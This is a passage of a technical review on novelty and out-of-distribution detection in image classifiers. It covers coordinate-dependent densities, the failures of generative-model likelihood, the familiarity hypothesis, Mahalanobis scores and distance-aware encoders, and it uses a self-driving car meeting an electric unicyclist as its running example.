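Each column contains four agreements, so the two pedestrians have no more in common than either has with the unicyclist. The same holds for any number of objects, *n*. A predicate on which two objects agree is either true of both or false of both, and it can be true or false of each of the other *n* − 2 objects. Two objects therefore agree on 2 × 2^(*n*−2) predicates, which is half of the 2^*n* total. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later proved a more general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling theorem and the grue problem.

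It is reasonable to call "rides on a wheel" a real property and "is either Ann or Uma" a contrived one, but doing so gives some predicates more weight than others. Some weightings may be better than others, but the theorem implies that a weighting has to come from somewhere other than the count. Comparing images pixel by pixel also uses a weighting, in which every pixel counts the same, so a red coat counts for more than a small wheel.

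### Density depends on the coordinates

An engineer might try to replace resemblance with rarity and flag whatever was improbable in the training data. For continuous measurements, every exact value has probability zero, so detectors use density instead, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Density therefore depends on what one measures. If *z* = *f*(*x*) is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, the new density is

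*p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) = *p*_X(*x*)/|*f*′(*x*)|,

so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot handles cubic boxes with edges of up to 1 metre, and the density of the edge length *x* is 2*x*. The robot could just as well record the area of a face, *x*², or the volume, *x*³. Each of these numbers determines the other two, so no information is lost, but the densities become 1 and 2/(3*x*):

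| Box | Density by edge | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m edge | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 m edge | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

A perfectly accurate density model can make either box look like the anomaly, or neither, depending on how size is measured. The small box has a ninth of the large one's density when size is measured by edge length, so it looks like the anomaly. The large box looks like the anomaly when size is measured by volume, and neither stands out when it is measured by face area.

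Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this can happen to almost any data. Given a density that is positive everywhere and almost any ranking of the inputs, some invertible change of coordinates produces densities with that ranking. Requiring a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in two or more dimensions, does not prevent this, because a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

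In one illustration, nearly all the pixels of an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. To a viewer, the white pixels are the anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colour values a thousand times as large as the white ones, so black and white have the same density, and a density detector flags only the grey. This result is accurate, since the grey pixels are the rarest, but the detector's criterion for an anomaly differs from the viewer's.

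People chose the coordinates of a digital image, usually for reasons unrelated to density models. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody designs a camera to confuse such a model, but they mention that manufacturers tuned film and sensors to do well on the "Shirley Card", a reference portrait for checking colour. The data engineers call raw already contains decisions about which differences to record and how finely.

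They suggest fixing this by dividing the density of familiar data by a second, "background" density. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Using density alone amounts to guessing that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the data arrived in. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that density is the best possible detector when this guess is right.

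### Why a wrong model can detect better

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which density does not determine what is novel, even with the coordinates fixed. Familiar data follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel data follow N(2,1). The detector models the familiar data as N(μ,1), which is accurate when μ = 0. It gives higher novelty scores to points further from μ, where the modeled density is lower.

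One can calculate the AUROC directly. Let *F* be a random familiar point and *N* a random novel one. The detector ranks them correctly when (*N* − μ)² > (*F* − μ)², or equivalently when

(*N* − *F*)(*N* + *F* − 2μ) > 0.

The sum and difference of *N* and *F* are independent, and each has mean 2 and variance 2. At μ = 0, the two factors are both positive with probability 0.921² and both negative with probability 0.079², so the AUROC is 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the familiar data increasingly badly, but the probability that the second factor is positive approaches 1 and the AUROC rises towards 0.921, the highest any detector can reach here.

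The accurate model flags a familiar point on the left, at −2.5, as highly unusual, although novelties almost never occur there. The model centred far to the left treats larger numbers as more novel, which is right when the novelties lie to the right. If the novelties followed N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the accurate model would still get 0.855. So the wrong model does better only because its error happens to match the direction in which the novelties lie.

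Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted bell curves to the representations that a standard network, ResNet-50, computes for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Detection of new categories improved steadily as they made the fit to the familiar images worse. They also describe a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breed frequencies makes each dog look 100 times as unusual as each cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats. They write that what counts as novel is "ultimately user-defined".

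### Generative models that prefer the wrong images

These might have remained theoretical worries if density models had worked well on images. Deep generative models are networks that learn the distribution of their training images, and many of them can assign any new image a likelihood, meaning its probability or density under the model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether novel images get low likelihoods. They trained a model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on pictures of clothing. The scores below are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

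| Training images | Unseen images of the same kind | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The novel images were more likely in both cases. Each colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.075 bits per number means that a model never trained on house numbers made a typical house number about 2^3300 times as likely as a typical animal or vehicle. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow did not fix it. Blank images of a single colour were the most likely of all, at 0.589 bits per number. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles.

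Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside of" the set of training photographs, because their pixel values have about the same average but vary less around it. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so data bunched near the middle get a higher average density than the data the curve was fitted to. As expected from this explanation, making pictures greyer raised their likelihood.

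Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put the point more generally. If novel images follow a distribution *q* and the model is *p*, their average log-likelihood is

E_q[log *p*(*x*)] = −KL(*q*‖*p*) − *H*(*q*).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the model, which is what a detector needs. The second is the entropy of the novel images. If they are simple and uniform enough, their low entropy can outweigh even a large divergence. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) conclude that Glow and similar models fail because they mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels. Those correlations are much the same in a picture of a shoe and a picture of a digit.

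### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured the simplicity of an image by how small a file an ordinary compression program could make of it. For models trained on the animals and vehicles, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9, so the file size alone would have detected novelties about as well, or as badly, as the model. Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size from the model's negative log-likelihood. This is a density ratio, with the compression program as the background model. These are the AUROCs for Glow:

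| Novel images | Likelihood alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Similar photographs of other categories | 0.582 | 0.736 |

The correction fixes the most embarrassing failures but helps much less in the last row, where the images differ from the training set in content but hardly in style. With PixelCNN++, another generative model, the score for those images rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. An electric unicycle on an ordinary street is the same kind of case.

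Another proposed fix tests for typicality. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But that sequence is very unlikely to occur, because nearly all the probability belongs to the many sequences with about 750 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality (2019)* therefore proposes flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. This solved many of the hard cases, but results on the same pair of image sets varied drastically between generative models.

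Whether a point is typical also depends on which property is measured. Li and colleagues consider points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions, where nearly all the points lie at about the same distance from the centre. A point at the exact centre is highly atypical in its distance but ordinary in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every point.

### Is the model at fault?

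Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no test can beat guessing against every possible kind of novelty, even if it uses the exact distribution of familiar data. A novelty score reduces an image to a single number, so even without an encoder it can lose the difference between a novel image and a familiar one. In one of their examples, familiar points form a round cloud in the plane. The novel points come from the same cloud, except that whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, one sign is flipped. This doesn't change any point's distance from the centre, so the densities are distributed exactly as before and the AUROC is 0.5. Someone who knew to check whether the signs matched would reach 0.75.

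Zhang and colleagues nevertheless blame the house-number failure on inaccurate models. They argue that collecting more photographs of animals and vehicles would never yield a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero and a perfect model would flag them all. They calculate that a tiny error is enough to make this detection fail. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 100 possible novel ones. If the model wrongly assigns one ten-thousandth of its probability to the novel images, each gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any familiar image. The model would still produce familiar images 99.99% of the time, and standard measures of its quality would hardly change.

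Le Lan and Dinh doubt that familiar and novel images are so cleanly separated, since adding even the slightest random noise to the pixels gives every image some positive density. Zhang and colleagues answer that where the true density is zero, no change of coordinates can make it positive. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on typicality that, like Le Lan and Dinh's, does not require a badly fitted model.

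If they are right, a perfect model of street images from 2010 would give electric unicycles zero density. But no finite set of photographs determines where the density is zero. Almost every new image differs from all the old ones, and the model has to give positive density to a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat but zero density to a person on an electric unicycle. Something in its design or training must make the unicycle count for more than the coat, so blaming the model's inaccuracy doesn't answer Goodman's question. Zhang and colleagues report that one can train a generative model to give low likelihood to a particular set of novel images with little harm to its performance on familiar ones, but this requires having those novel images.

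### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted images, later became the state of the art in image generation, but they share some of Glow's weaknesses. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models (2023)* showed that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods too, and proposed a similar correction. Li and colleagues tested a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures, which it could often restore accurately from noise even though it had never trained on them.

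A common detector adds noise to an image and measures how badly a diffusion model restores it. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, also find that diffusion models may restore novel images as well as familiar ones, or better. They add a second signal, the sensitivity of the network's internal features, which raises the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods. The gain comes from inspecting a learned representation, which raw-data detection was supposed to make unnecessary. Järve and colleagues go further and fit their diffusion model to a pretrained network's representations instead of to pixels.

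Outside photography, diffusion likelihoods have done better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs (2025)*, they closely matched independent measures of how novel a molecular complex was and, across eight data sets, tracked the errors of a separate prediction program trained on the same data. *Towards a Certificate of Trust (2025)* describes a similar link in scientific models between prediction error and the joint likelihood of an input and its prediction, although the link became clear only after long training. In *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation (2025)*, a robot hand samples several possible movements from its current state, averages their likelihoods, and begins a recovery movement if the average is below a threshold.

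A likely reason for these successes is that the designers had already chosen what to measure. Data on a molecule's structure or a robot hand's state leaves out most of what is irrelevant to the task, whereas a photograph mixes relevant details with lighting, background and clothing.

### What raw-data checks can do

Checks on raw data are still useful for catching sensor faults and gross changes. A camera that outputs static is easy to detect, since likelihood alone separated random noise from photographs perfectly. A covered lens produces an image of nearly one colour, to which an uncorrected model may assign a higher likelihood than to any street scene, but correcting for complexity fixes this.

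To detect subtler novelties, somebody has to choose what to measure. A fruit fly's novelty detector for smells starts from receptors that evolution selected, and an engineer can choose measurements deliberately. Suppose the car from 2010 also tracks the height and speed of every upright figure and fits a density to those two numbers. A unicyclist at 50 km/h is far outside anything recorded for pedestrians, so the car can slow down without any concept of a unicycle. A unicyclist at walking pace would pass as a pedestrian, but the prediction for a pedestrian is roughly right as long as he keeps to that pace.

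This counts against the comprehension claim, at least for novelties of this kind. The engineers would need to know that speed matters in a collision, which is much less than they would need to know to predict how a unicyclist steers. But the detector covers only the features they thought of. Someone carrying a large pane of glass across the road has an ordinary height and speed, so the car would treat them like any other pedestrian and might pass close enough to hit the glass.

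## Experiments on what image-classifier detectors respond to

Most image detectors compute a novelty score from the representation of an already trained classifier, rather than modeling pixels or using hand-picked measurements. They therefore depend on which features the classifier's training preserved. Experiments have separated two failures that look the same from a detector's output. The representation may lack the feature that marks an object as new, or it may contain the feature while the score gives it almost no weight.

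### Two ways to score a representation

A classifier's last layer turns the representation *z* into one number per category, called a logit. The logit for category *k* is a weighted sum,

ℓ_k(*z*) = Σ_j *w*_kj *z*_j,

where *z*_j is how strongly feature *j* responds to the image and *w*_kj is how much that feature counts towards category *k*. The maximum-logit detector takes the largest of these sums and treats a small value as a sign of novelty, so its novelty score is −max_k ℓ_k(*z*).

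An older detector uses the classifier's highest probability instead. The network computes its probabilities by exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a car's classifier has two categories, pedestrian and cyclist. An ordinary pedestrian produces logits of 10 and 4, and something odd produces 7 and 1. The probability of "pedestrian" is 99.8% both times, but the maximum logit drops from 10 to 7.

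The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and measures how far *z* lies from the nearest category. The detector computes the mean representation μ_c of each category and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. The novelty score is

*M*(*z*) = min_c (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 10 in the first adds 1 to the score, while a shift of 5 in the second adds 25.

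### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the maximum logit works as well as it does. They suggested that the detector succeeds mainly because a novel image lacks familiar features, not because it contains new ones. A network trained without elephants has no features for trunks and tusks, so it can't use them to detect an elephant. Instead, the elephant's head fails to activate the features that the heads of known animals activate, and every logit is low.

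They began by counting how many features exceeded a fixed threshold in a network trained on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The count was about ten for an image from a known category and about six for an image from the other four. Training had pulled the known categories outwards into clusters, while most of the novel images stayed near the centre of the feature space.

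The next experiment tested whether those missing features belonged to the object or the background. It used PASCAL, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object. The network trained on eight categories, including birds, boats and trains, with extra ImageNet pictures to enlarge the training set. Seven other categories, including cats, buses and sofas, served as novelties.

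Dietterich and Guyer blurred the outlined object in each familiar image, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakened had been responding to the object. They also measured how much each feature lowered a novel image's top logit below its usual value. For the image with the highest novelty score, the total shortfall was 7.53, and 6.23 of it came from features that respond to known objects and count in favour of the category. Across all 857 novel images, such features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

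The hypothesis also predicts that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance. The logit uses weights that training has chosen for each category, whereas the distance weights a feature only by how much it varies across the whole training set. The AUROCs agreed:

| Test | Maximum logit | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel categories | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
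| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 novel | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 novel | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 easier novel | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 harder novel | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

Another prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look novel. The PASCAL network separated known from novel objects with an AUROC of 0.671 when both were sharp. The AUROC fell to 0.540 when the known objects were blurred and the novel ones were left sharp. A car with such a detector would tend to flag a pedestrian half hidden behind a van as novel.

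The opposite error, missing something novel, is more dangerous. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. A network trained to recognize elephants still detects the familiar features, so the elephant logit stays high and the wings have no effect. A photograph of a familiar object next to a novel one causes the same problem, unless the software first isolates each object and scores it separately. An electric unicyclist seen from the front is a similar case, because the rider looks like a pedestrian with something small added.

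If the hypothesis is right, it somewhat weakens the encoding claim. A representation can separate elephants from known animals without a feature for trunks, because a weak response from its existing features is enough. This works for objects that are strange throughout but not for familiar objects with something added, and many new vehicles consist of a person plus something.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) tries to score the additions directly. It uses a network pretrained on a large collection, whose early layers compute a wide range of features. It then measures how much of an image's features the network's final encoding does not account for. This could register the wings if the early layers respond to wings.

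### What later tests found

Dietterich and Guyer worked mostly with convolutional networks, several of them small. Dietterich later reported similar results for vision transformers, the design behind most large image models since. The finding that the Mahalanobis distance performs poorly has held up less well. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, scale every representation to the same length, then divide the distance to the nearest category by the variance of the distances to all categories. Without tuning, this method averaged 0.891 across 11 ImageNet networks, although it was tested on different novelties from those in the table.

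The maximum logit has still outperformed other scores where the novelty closely resembles something known. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, trained one network on 745 species of bird and another on 1,501 species of insect, then tested them on new species at seven degrees of taxonomic distance. For new species from a genus included in the training data, the maximum logit was the best score they tried, but it reached only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. In what they call the "familiarity trap", a new species shares so many features with its relatives that the network confidently classifies it as one of them. Training designed to discourage shared features raised the figure for birds to just 0.699.

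Detection mostly improved as the new species became more distant on the tree of life. However, plants and fungi were harder to detect than unfamiliar animals, even though they are more distantly related to birds and insects. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs. That fits the familiarity hypothesis well, since leaves would activate features that the network had learned to associate with birds.

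What the classifier attends to also affects which additions its detectors catch. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied a network that classifies skin lesions, which are reddish brown. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin, but no training image contained ink. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though black looks less like a lesion and should stand out more. The pattern held when the researchers recoloured the colour charts beside some lesions, so it wasn't due to which photographs happened to contain each colour. Most of the 40 methods they tested did worse on marks that didn't resemble the lesions.

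They attribute this to Σ⁻¹, which makes the Mahalanobis distance discount directions in which the representations of familiar images already vary a lot. The colour differences fell mainly along these directions, and removing those directions reduced the effect for several methods. So in some cases the representation did contain information about the ink, but in directions to which the formula gave little weight.

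### Missing features and unweighted features

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, proposed telling the two failures apart with an "oracle", a classifier trained on labelled representations of both familiar and novel images. Balachandran later used the same kind of test. If the oracle does well, the score is at fault, and if it does badly, the encoder needs improvement. Garrepalli concluded that both the score and the encoder needed improvement.

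Li and colleagues used an oracle to divide up the errors of the Mahalanobis distance on four networks trained on ImageNet. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains new categories of object, and also included close-up textures and unfamiliar plants and animals. They attribute the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 to indistinguishable features, an error that no score computed from those features can remove. However, their oracle could draw only a straight boundary between familiar and novel images, so a more flexible one might narrow the gap slightly.

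On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from novel images. This is a milder form of the overlap between dogs and cats that limited the AUROC to 0.537 in the small network. This part of the error shrinks only slowly as networks get larger.

A second part of the error comes from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the few directions that best separated each novel collection from ImageNet, and the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the error that a better score could have removed. But the choice of directions did not carry over to other collections. Using only the 32 best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the same network clearly worse at detecting textures and at detecting plants and animals.

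Irrelevant features can make a novelty harder to detect. Suppose a representation has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, and a novelty shifts just one of them by 5. A detector that checked only that feature would have an AUROC above 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 512. For familiar images this sum averages 512 with a standard deviation of about 32, and the novelty adds only 25, so the AUROC falls to about 0.71. With 32 features, it would be about 0.95.

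*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes the same dilution in networks that locate objects in a scene. It recommends measuring distance at the last layer before the network specialises in its known categories, because later layers need not preserve the features that distinguish an unknown object. This addresses the missing features but does not remove the dilution.

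Unfamiliar images also do not produce a clear pattern that a detector could look for. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet networks on microscopy images and images of rangoli, decorative floor patterns from South Asia. Images of a single unfamiliar kind produced much less consistent activity than images of a familiar category, and the networks assigned the unfamiliar images many unrelated labels. The networks may well have extracted useful features from each image, but those features did not make the images recognisable as a group.

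Lee and Kang tested whether weights learned from a few known novelties also work on unknown ones. They fitted a linear detector to several collections of novel images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, the detector reached 0.945 on new images from a collection it had trained on, but only 0.747 on a collection it had not trained on. Their score that learns nothing from novelties reached 0.808, so training on known novelties made the detector worse at finding unknown ones. On ImageNet, the detector dropped from 0.989 to 0.917, which was still better than the untrained score's 0.891.

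Their results also affect how to interpret an oracle's high score, because most of the oracle's advantage comes from recognising one particular collection. The score means that the representation separates those particular novelties from familiar images, but not that a general direction for novelty exists.

Li and colleagues got a similar result by adding a category for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network was good at placing bottles and cans in the extra category, since these resemble cups, but it could not do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines.

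The encoding claim describes the failure caused by missing features, and the dogs, at 0.537, are a very clear case. When the features are present but unweighted, the encoding claim's condition is met and detection still fails. The comprehension claim isn't needed to explain this second failure. The oracle is a list of weights, with no understanding of any animal or object in these tests, and that list is what the ordinary detector lacks. But the list depends on which novelty turns up, so having it in advance requires already knowing something about the novelty. This requirement is weaker than the comprehension claim, but it is still a serious obstacle for a detector meant to catch things that nobody foresaw.

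### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about novelty

Another problem with scores based on logits or probabilities is that they reflect a classifier's uncertainty about which of its known labels to assign, while a detector has to determine whether any of them applies. Li and colleagues argue that people have treated these as the same quantity, even though a classifier can be uncertain about an image from a known class and confident about an image that belongs to none.

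An image can be familiar and still have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects from different categories, so it is reasonable for a network to divide its probability among those categories. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. The photographs had more than one right answer, but they came from the same source as the training images and were not novel.

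Classifiers can also be confident about the labels they give novel images. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Larger ImageNet classifiers were as confident about close-ups of striped surfaces as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three collections of novel images, detectors using the highest class probability accepted an average of 66.5% of novel images as familiar at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images (a measure called FPR@95). Detectors using the maximum logit or either of two related scores also accepted more than 60% on average.

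A common response is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and look for disagreement among them. Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over the weights of a single network. Both separate the total uncertainty into two parts. One part is ambiguity in the image, which every network would report. The other, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing which network is right:

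total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks.

Take two networks that choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", with uncertainty in bits:

| Probability of "pedestrian" | Total | Average of each | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first row could be a pedestrian standing in front of a cyclist. Disagreement gives the right result here, since the scene is ambiguous but not novel. In the second row, the networks have learned different rules, and a strange object has exposed the difference. The third row could be the electric unicyclist. Both networks have learned that an upright body with a head and legs is a pedestrian, so they agree.

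Li and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates. With unlimited data, only one network would remain plausible, so there would be no disagreement between networks, even though novel objects would still exist. They illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. More training data made it worse at detecting novel objects, until it was close to an ordinary network with no uncertainty about its weights.

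This argument is strong but not fully general, because data removes uncertainty only about the features that vary in it. In the toy case of the car from 2010, the second bit was 0 in every training image. If the encoder keeps that bit, no number of pedestrian images will determine how much weight the classifier should give it, and a Bayesian classifier will still be uncertain when the bit is first 1. That may be part of why Lang and colleagues found that disagreement within an ensemble was the best score for the most distant species but not for the closest ones. A fungus is more likely than a new finch to activate combinations of features whose weight the training data didn't determine. If the encoder drops the bit, however, an ensemble of last layers receives the same input whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the bit can't make their predictions differ.

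### Encoders that preserve distance

Distance-aware networks are an attempt to stop the encoder from dropping such things. The best-known designs are DUQ, SNGP and DDU, all from the early 2020s. Each restricts the encoder during training so that different inputs keep different representations. The ideal is a constraint on both sides,

*a*‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x* − *x*′‖,

for some positive constants *a* and *b*. The upper bound keeps small changes in the image from causing large jumps in the representation. The lower bound is the one that rules out feature collapse, since two different images can no longer share a representation.

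During training, DUQ penalises the network for responding too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. It then scores an image by its distance from the centre of each category. SNGP and DDU rely on residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction *g*(*x*) to its input instead of replacing it. Scaling down the layer's weights can ensure that *g* never changes by more than a fraction *c* of the change in *x*. If *c* is below 1, the correction cannot cancel the original difference, so the layer's output changes by between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c* times as much as its input. SNGP then adds an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, while DDU fits a density to the representations. On standard pairs of small image collections, their designers found that one such network detected novelties about as well as an ensemble of ordinary ones, with a fraction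 of the computation.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *c* = 0.5, ten layers could shrink one difference to a thousandth of its size and magnify another 58 times. The guarantee also fails wherever a network reduces the number of dimensions. A typical colour image for these networks has 150,528 numbers and a ResNet-18 representation has 512, and any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one gives some different inputs the same output. The bound might still hold for realistic photographs, which occupy only a small part of the larger space, but the layer-by-layer argument doesn't establish that.

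Testing for collapse seems safer than assuming its absence. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a thesis whose main example is a camera-guided aircraft on a runway, proposes such a test. An engineer holds back a section of the training data and checks that the finished network does not map it onto the rest. This can reveal a collapse that involves known things, such as cyclists, which an engineer could hold back from a car's training set, but it can't be run on vehicles that don't exist yet.

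A more basic objection would apply even if the constraint held perfectly. The constraint preserves distances between pixel values, so the lower bound guarantees a large separation for a change in daylight but only a tiny one for the unicycle's wheel. Distance-aware encoders do answer the encoding claim in its simplest form, because they preserve the information. They do not resolve Goodman's question of which differences deserve weight.

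### New categories and altered lighting

Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, measured how badly ordinary detectors confuse these two kinds of change. The encoder knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The test batches contained either clean images of known categories, images of known categories with altered lighting and colour, or a half-and-half mixture of known and new categories. Oda applied three standard scores: the highest probability, the Mahalanobis distance, and an "energy" score that combines all the logits. These are the AUROCs, together with those for Oda's own method:

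| Comparison | Three standard scores | Oda's method |
|---|---|---|
| New categories against clean images | 0.94 to 1.00 | not the point of the test |
| New categories against altered lighting and colour | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.99 |

The second row shows that, despite the apparent success in the first, the scores were responding to change in general and could not distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one in different light. A car with a threshold low enough to catch unicycles would also stop when the sun went down. With a much larger pretrained encoder and 50 known categories from CIFAR-100, the standard scores separated new categories from altered images with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.68, so a better representation helped somewhat.

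Oda's method cannot replace these detectors because it needs a batch of labeled images, with the new categories labeled "other". It checks whether the relation between image and label has changed, which a change of lighting does not affect. Oda therefore says that the standard scores are not failing at their own task. Having the network label the images would not help, since a label computed from an image contains no information that the image lacked.

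An encoder that ignores lighting would do better on the second comparison, since altered images would then look like clean ones. Oda's smaller encoder was not trained to do this. Designers can train for it by randomly altering the colours of training images while leaving the labels unchanged. Doing so relies on a crude judgement about what matters, which takes far less understanding than predicting traffic, so the result gives the comprehension claim only limited support. But the judgement comes from the designers, and it applies to every later image. An encoder that has learned to ignore colour will also ignore it when a new kind of emergency vehicle differs from an ordinary van only in the colour of its lights.

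## Experiments that widen what the representation encodes

If detectors miss novelties because the encoder doesn't encode the features that make them new, training it to encode more features should improve detection. Dietterich's expectation that foundation models would have the features to represent a OneWheel depends on this. Researchers have tested the idea by adding categories, enlarging networks, pretraining them on broad collections of images and measuring novelty at different layers. Detection usually improved, but how much depended heavily on the kind of novelty.

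### Extra categories and better classifiers

Dietterich and Guyer ran a simple version of the test in 2022. They chose ten categories of CIFAR-100 as known and another ten as novel. They trained one network on the known categories only and a second on those plus the remaining 80. They scored novelty in both networks using only the logits of the ten known categories, so the 80 extra categories could help only by changing the features. The AUROC of the maximum logit, averaged over five random choices of categories, was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second.

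The encoding claim predicts a gain like this, but the gain doesn't seem to have come from new features for the novel objects. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which should respond to any unusual activity, reached only 0.588 with the extra categories, compared with 0.540 without them. Dietterich and Guyer found that many features had become more specialised, so fewer of them would respond to an object outside the known categories.

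The auxiliary categories were also similar to the novel ones. CIFAR-100 arranges its categories in 20 groups of five, and one group consists of bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains. If the random draw made motorcycles novel, at least one of the other four was almost certainly among the 80. The experiment therefore shows that having learned about things similar to the novelty helps. An engineer who doesn't know what the novelty will be can't ensure that the extra categories include something similar.

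Also in 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers that were better at sorting known categories were also better at detecting unknown ones. Using the maximum logit as the score, a well-trained classifier could match detectors designed for the purpose. Later work found limits to this link. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ImageNet networks with the same ResNet-50 design but different training recipes. Across 21 detectors, the average detection AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe. It then fell slightly for recipes that raised accuracy further through strong regularization, such as blending pairs of training images.

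Extra images can also do harm, depending on how training uses them. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known categories for any image from a second collection. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new categories but not of handwritten digits, probably because digits look unlike photographs. It also cut the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A car trained this way might notice more strange vehicles but recognise fewer ordinary ones in fog.

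### What larger networks still miss

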